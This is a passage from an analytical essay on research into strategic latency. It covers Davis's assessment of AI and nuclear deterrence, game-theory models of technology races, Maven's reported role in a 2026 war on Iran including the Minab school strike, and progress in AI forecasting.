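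In their own chapter, on terrorism, they used a stricter test, counting an effect as strategic only if it significantly shifted the balance of power. A costly but temporary disruption did not qualify. By this test they did not consider small chemical reactors a "game changer", because terrorists already had other ways of making chemical weapons and it was unclear what advantage the reactors offered. Davis had been much more alarmed in 2011, when he wrote that small-scale manufacturing might let individuals make weapons of mass destruction.

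He had also cited a congressional commission's report as an example of expert concern about biological weapons. The commission predicted in 2008 that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. In 2018 Davis and Nacht quoted the forecast when discussing why there had been so few attacks, and noted that events had not borne out years of such warnings. They still regarded a stolen nuclear weapon as a strategic threat and reserved judgement on new biology.

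### The case for older technology

In his chapter of the Davis and Nacht book, the economist David Chu questioned whether new technology deserved so much attention. Improvised bombs, which he regarded as a form of mine and so a very old idea, had caused American forces great difficulty in Iraq and Afghanistan. The AC-130 gunship, essentially a howitzer mounted in a transport plane, combined existing technologies very effectively. The US Navy ran into trouble when it put several unproven technologies into its newest aircraft carrier at once.

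Chu argued that a new weapon succeeds only if its owner has a sound plan for using it, a reliable design, enough production and well-trained people. Iraq had some advanced equipment in the 1991 Gulf War but could not use it well. Chu wanted analysts to study an opponent's goals and the choices its culture and institutions allow, rather than start from what a technology makes possible.

Not all of his examples favour old technology. In January 1981, outgoing Pentagon officials struggled to find a compelling military reason for the Global Positioning System, which later transformed warfare and civilian life. Analysts who preferred proven tools would also have undervalued it. The case better supports another of Chu's recommendations, to spend less effort on predicting technology and more on adapting quickly to surprises.

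### When a technological lead becomes expensive

Leo Blanken of NPS and Jason Lepore used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to study competition over technology. In their first model, each state can improve its own technology or copy what its rival deploys.

As an invented example, suppose the leader's technology stands at 100 and the rival's at 50, and research can improve either by 20 percent. If the leader deploys all of its technology, the rival copies it and reaches 100, while the leader advances to 120. If the leader deploys only 60, the rival gains nothing by copying, because its own research would also take it to 60. The leader is weaker today, but its future lead is 60 instead of 20. Blanken and Lepore found that holding back becomes more important when technology advances quickly. This is another reason to be careful with Davis's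 evidence, since a government that leaves a technology unused may be protecting its lead.

In their second model, a private company owns the invention and sells it to the highest bidder. Suppose the invention is worth 2 to whichever state buys it, and the other state loses 2 in relative power. Each state will pay up to 4 to gain 2 rather than lose 2, so they bid the price up to 4. The winner pays 4 for something worth 2 and the loser still loses 2, so both are 2 worse off than if nobody had invented it. In the model, private buyers outbid both states half the time, and the states lose nothing in those cases, so each state's average loss is 1.

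Without the fear of losing the invention to a rival, each state would pay no more than 2. This supports Davis's view that insecurity drives states to acquire weapons and shows why restraint is hard for one state alone. If one state refuses to bid, the other gets the invention for less.

Blanken and Lepore examined two remedies. In their model, banning sales to the rival turns the home state's average loss of 1 into a gain of 1/24. Persuading inventors to prefer their own country leaves the state better off only if they value a dollar from the rival at less than 50 cents. Blanken and Lepore accepted that neither remedy would be easy, because nobody knows in advance which inventions will matter.

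They concluded that a thriving private technology sector can be a liability for the leading military power. That conclusion depends heavily on their ignoring most of an invention's benefit to society and its contribution to later inventions, both of which could easily outweigh the cost of a bidding war. The model shows convincingly how a state could waste money on denying technology to a rival, but it is weak evidence that the United States would be safer with fewer inventive companies.

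NPS supported this research through a grant awarded by a Navy logistics office in San Diego. A Navy office in the same city signed PASCC's awards, but Blanken and Lepore did not name PASCC in their acknowledgement. Davis and Nacht credited the Livermore centre with funding the research for the whole volume and thanked an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense for supporting work at NPS.

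### Davis's later work

Davis drew a general conclusion from the 2018 book in *Technology Innovation Is Great, But Strategy Is Better*, an essay he wrote with Blanken. They argued that technologies have strategic effects only through the people and institutions that use them. One of their examples came from C. Wes Spain's chapter on shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, which analysts had expected to change warfare far more than they did. Blanken and Davis wanted the Pentagon to decide which threats mattered most and then choose a mix of old and new technology to meet them. This was close to Davis's position in 2011, but he was now more concerned with what the United States should buy than with international restraint.

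Davis published a separate paper on AI in March 2019. That May he told a panel that strategic latency was the potential of technology, "new or old", to shift the global balance of power, according to SMA's *Strategic Latency* (2019), a summary from a Pentagon research programme. The panel was part of a series for US Special Operations Command, and the next book, Center for Global Security Research's *Strategic Latency Unleashed* (2021), was aimed at the same audience. It covered technology in a "revisionist global order" and the implications for special operations forces, according to its subtitle. The book was again a Livermore project under the Department of Energy. Davis edited it with four others, including Jennifer Snow, who had spoken on the panel as an officer at the command.

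After that book, the Center for Global Security Research lists one more paper under Davis's name, *Aligning Arms Control with the New Security Environment*, from May 2024. A second entry with the same title and date names Michael Albertson.

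## Davis's assessment of AI and nuclear deterrence

Davis thought that AI, like many technologies before it, had great latent military potential. In *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* (2019), he asked which military uses were likely soon and whether any of them could upset nuclear deterrence. He drew on a workshop the Livermore centre held in September 2018 with Technology for Global Security, a non-governmental organisation. He described the paper as an initial survey that would set an agenda without examining any question in depth, and he offered no experiments or probability estimates.

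Davis mostly used "AI" to mean software that finds patterns in large amounts of data. He divided its uses in war into two levels. Operational uses affect how armed forces fight. His examples were drones that navigate in formation, more detailed war games, and software that searches images, text and trade records for signs of a secret weapons programme. Strategic uses could change leaders' decisions about whether to start, widen or end a war. His examples were intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), precise attacks on an enemy's most important weapons, missile defence and cyber operations.

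The strategic and operational levels are hard to keep apart. In March, Davis gave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to make sense of surveillance data, as an example of strategic ISR. In October the National Defense University's journal *PRISM* published a revised version, *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* (2019), which placed Maven at the operational level instead. Maven's first task was to help find Islamic State fighters, but software that can find their trucks might also help to find missile launchers.

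### From better surveillance to fear of a first strike

Davis's main concern was that AI could help a country carry out a disarming first strike. AI-assisted intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance would find and track the opponent's launchers, precision weapons would destroy most of them before they moved, and missile defences would stop any missiles the remaining launchers fired.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that B has 100 missiles with one warhead each. Without AI, A expects to destroy 60 of them and intercept half of the remaining 40, so 20 warheads arrive. With AI, A expects to destroy 90 and intercept 80 percent of the remaining ten, so two arrive. B's leaders have good reason to be alarmed, because the number of warheads they can expect to land in retaliation has fallen by 90 percent, but A's leaders still expect to lose two cities.

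Two arriving warheads is only an average. If each interception succeeds or fails independently, A has about an 11 percent chance of stopping all ten warheads. Failures may also happen together. Suppose that nine times out of ten A's software works perfectly and A destroys all 100 missiles, but one time in ten B's decoys defeat the software and A destroys none. A still destroys 90 missiles on average, but in the bad case about 20 warheads arrive. A cannot rehearse the attack against B's real forces to find out which case to expect.

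Davis believed that fear of attack would grow but that the logic of deterrence would hold. He wrote that slightly better odds of destroying nearly all of an enemy's weapons would still leave a catastrophic risk, and that nobody knew what would follow such a war. He added that capability alone does not explain an attack. Before Pearl Harbor, the United States knew that Japan could reach Hawaii but misjudged the risks that Japan's leaders would take. The example counts against his confidence in deterrence, since those leaders accepted very poor odds.

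Davis expected threatened countries to harden and camouflage their forces and to build weapons that evade defences, because fear of a disarming strike is enough to make a country react. He interpreted Vladimir Putin's March 2018 boast about "invincible" new weapons as an attempt to preserve Russia's ability to retaliate. Such measures can restore stability. Davis was more worried that countries might prepare to launch on warning if AI ever made it possible to track submarines. Stefanick's later calculations suggest that such tracking is unlikely to be possible for decades.

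### Davis's four conclusions

Davis reached four conclusions about deterrence:

1. AI could make governments more afraid of a surprise attack.
2. It would have mixed effects on stability in Asia and Europe.
3. Under some conditions, competition in military AI could strengthen deterrence.
4. Uncertainty about AI could lead to consequences that nobody intended.

Davis expected the regional effects within five to ten years. Russia and China have built missiles and defences to keep American forces away from their borders, and AI might help the United States and its allies overcome them. This would reassure the allies and discourage an attack on them. But if Russia or China started a war anyway and began to lose badly, its leaders might use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat.

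Davis argued that no country would keep its lead for long, and that a new balance of power could be stable once rivals had similar systems. Whether it is stable depends on what the systems can do. Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each, and each can destroy 90 of the other's with conventional weapons. Their forces are equal, but whichever strikes first keeps 100 missiles and leaves the other with ten, so both have a reason to strike early in a crisis. If they use AI to hide their missiles instead, neither gains much by striking first. Davis's conclusion holds only when competition leaves both sides able to retaliate.

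### Data, speed and human control

Davis called data the possible "Achilles' heel" of AI. Data may be old or biased, and image-recognition software confuses similar objects and sometimes detects things that are not there. An enemy can make these problems worse by using camouflage and decoys or by corrupting the data. Because people often cannot tell how the software reached its answer, they may not notice an error until the software has directed an attack at the wrong target.

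Davis feared that even when the software worked, faster surveillance and weapons would leave less time for diplomacy. On 19 October 1962, three days into the Cuban Missile Crisis, General Curtis LeMay told President Kennedy that he saw no solution except immediate military action. Kennedy waited, and diplomats settled the crisis little more than a week later. The battlefield systems designers had in mind would not take account of negotiations, so they might recommend an attack just as a settlement was near.

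He also expected surprises when many AI systems operated close together, especially systems that opposing countries had built and never tested against each other. Much simpler machines have caused such surprises. Harold Trinkunas and Herbert Lin (2026), in their *Introduction* to a roundtable on emerging technology, retell an incident from the same crisis in 1962. A bear set off an intruder alarm at a base near Duluth, Minnesota, and the alert spread to other bases. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, signalling that war had begun. An officer realised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

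Debates about military AI often concern whether a human remains "in the loop", meaning able to approve or stop an action. Davis thought too many people might be in the loop. Dozens of systems would each report to a separate chain of command across different services, agencies, contractors and allies. Everyone might do their job properly while nobody could see the whole operation or had clear authority to halt it.

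### Maven in the Iran war

Davis's example was put to use on a very large scale in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reported that, according to senior American officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. The system now runs on Palantir software. In the Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) counted more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours, an average of more than one every 90 seconds, and 13,000 after a month.

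This did not bring a quick victory. By July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted their target list, and in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken speed and scale for success, and that operators had very little time to check whether each target was legitimate.

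On the first day, a cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Klare's article puts it at more than 170. American officials have told reporters that the United States was responsible, but the causes are still in dispute:

- The American military apparently thought it was hitting a nearby Revolutionary Guard naval base, according to GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war*. GZERO Media also cautions that people blame AI for such mistakes even without evidence that anyone used it.
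- Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, traces the error to a military record that nobody had properly updated after the site changed.
- Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators blamed faulty intelligence, old images and excessive use of Maven. This comes from a French summary, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, whose headline goes further and presents Palantir's AI as the origin of the strike.
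- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The accounts agree most closely that the intelligence was outdated, and Davis had listed outdated data among the dangers he identified. Maven's role is less certain, because human planners could have made the same mistake with the same record. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, working without AI, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on preventing civilian deaths, told O'Connor that such errors often come from assumptions that nobody challenges. He thought AI could make these errors happen faster if it merely copied existing procedures.

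The war did not test nuclear deterrence, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. It does suggest that a disarming strike would be hard to carry out. At Minab the military apparently had the wrong information about a fixed site, and a mobile launcher's recorded position may be out of date within an hour. But the opening attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Leaders of nuclear-armed countries may now be more afraid of a sudden attack on themselves, whether or not AI was decisive in killing him.

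### Predicting wars

Davis wrote that machine learning could not predict sports results, elections or wars reliably enough to guide decisions about war. In March 2019 he added that governments could not and would not leave those decisions to predictive software. In the *PRISM* version, he kept only the claim that they could not.

Machines have since become much better forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94 percent of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

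De Neufville (2026) reported a similar result in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writing that AI agents had become statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on another test, ForecastBench. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the separate Forecasting Research Institute produced the finding.

These results make any suggestion that machines forecast much worse than people out of date, but they do not meet Davis's standard, which was whether a forecast is reliable enough to justify a war. He warned that even a 90 percent success rate could mislead leaders. When attacks are rare, most of a system's warnings can be false even at that rate. Suppose ten of every 1,000 crises end in a surprise attack, and a system is right 90 percent of the time whether or not an attack is coming. It would warn of nine of the ten attacks but also give 99 false alarms in the other 990 crises.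 Only nine of its 108 warnings, or one in 12, would be correct, so a government that struck first at every warning would start 99 unnecessary wars.

A human forecaster with the same record would be just as dangerous. The case for using AI is therefore stronger when it advises leaders who would otherwise rely on a worse forecast, and much weaker when its warning would trigger an attack. Forecasting contests also include many questions with clear answers, but nuclear crises are rare, and a government preparing an attack will try to deceive the forecaster.

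Davis's view of general AI needs more revision. In 2019 he distinguished narrow AI, tools for specific tasks, from general AI, which would reproduce the functions of the human brain. He reported that most experts thought general AI was a long way off. Language models now handle a very wide range of work, and de Neufville points out that they can solve important open problems in mathematics. People still disagree about what counts as general AI, but AI is no longer well described as a collection of separate tools.

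This creates a danger that Davis did not discuss. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have argued that a country might consider a preventive strike if a rival were close to building AI far more capable than people. AI would then be a reason for the attack as well as a means of finding targets. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, doubts that governments could easily deter such a project. They would struggle to define when it became intolerable or to recognise when a rival had reached that point, and armed forces would still need to learn how to use the AI.

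### How other researchers judge the danger

Researchers disagree about how vulnerable nuclear forces are becoming. *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, Multi-domain Complexity, and Strategic Stability*, which Roberts (2021) wrote for the Livermore centre, reviews the English-language research available at the end of 2020. It quotes Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argued that accurate weapons had largely defeated hardened shelters and that better sensors were making forces harder to hide. Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson replied that AI had technical limits and would bring only modest improvements.

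Roberts found that nearly every hypothesis about new technology had a counter-hypothesis, with little real data to decide between them. He quoted Davis on both sides of whether AI would confuse leaders in a crisis or help them understand an enemy. He criticised researchers for seldom estimating when a technology would be ready, which makes separate problems look as if they will all arrive together. He agreed with Davis on the main point, that no technology in sight seemed likely to eliminate a rival's ability to retaliate. Davis had helped to compile the bibliography for the review, so the agreement is not fully independent.

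Lonergan argues against expecting AI to have one overall effect on deterrence, because "military AI" covers many tools and deterrence has several parts. A threat has to be credible, but the other side must also believe that it will be safe if it holds back. If one state lets AI start a retaliatory attack that nobody can recall, its adversary may take the threat more seriously but may also fear that the system will attack by mistake. Lonergan also cites Edward Geist's argument that AI may be more useful for deception than for finding targets, which would help mobile missiles survive.

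Trinkunas and Lin describe the contributors to their roundtable as pessimistic about the short to medium term. Trinkunas once chaired the NPS department that included the Center on Contemporary Conflict. He and Lin accept that decoys and corrupted data might protect nuclear forces, but they identify a weakness in counting surviving warheads. If one state attacks with conventional weapons, its opponent's leaders must decide whether to use nuclear weapons first, and the attacker may expect them to hesitate.

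In the earlier illustration, two warheads arrived on average because B launched all ten of its surviving missiles. Suppose A's leaders think there is only a 50 percent chance that B will launch. The expected number of arriving warheads falls from two to one, and the chance that none arrives rises from about 11 percent to about 55 percent. Most leaders would still find that gamble appalling. But deterrence has weakened even though A's sensors and missile defences have not improved further, and Davis's case that deterrence is durable is weaker for conventional attacks than for nuclear ones.

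Trinkunas and Lin also doubt that leaders in a crisis would calculate so carefully. People who are surprised or short of time tend to rely on mental shortcuts, and overconfidence can make an attack look easier than it is. Davis accepted that propaganda produced with AI might distort leaders' judgement, but he otherwise expected them to recognise a catastrophic risk.

One remedy Trinkunas and Lin suggest is for the United States to give up its land-based missiles, which sit in fixed silos that an enemy can target, and rely on submarines and aircraft. A president could then wait for nuclear explosions to confirm an attack before deciding how to respond, so a false alarm would be much less likely to start a war. The plan would work even if AI surveillance kept improving on land, but it would depend heavily on submarines remaining hard to find.
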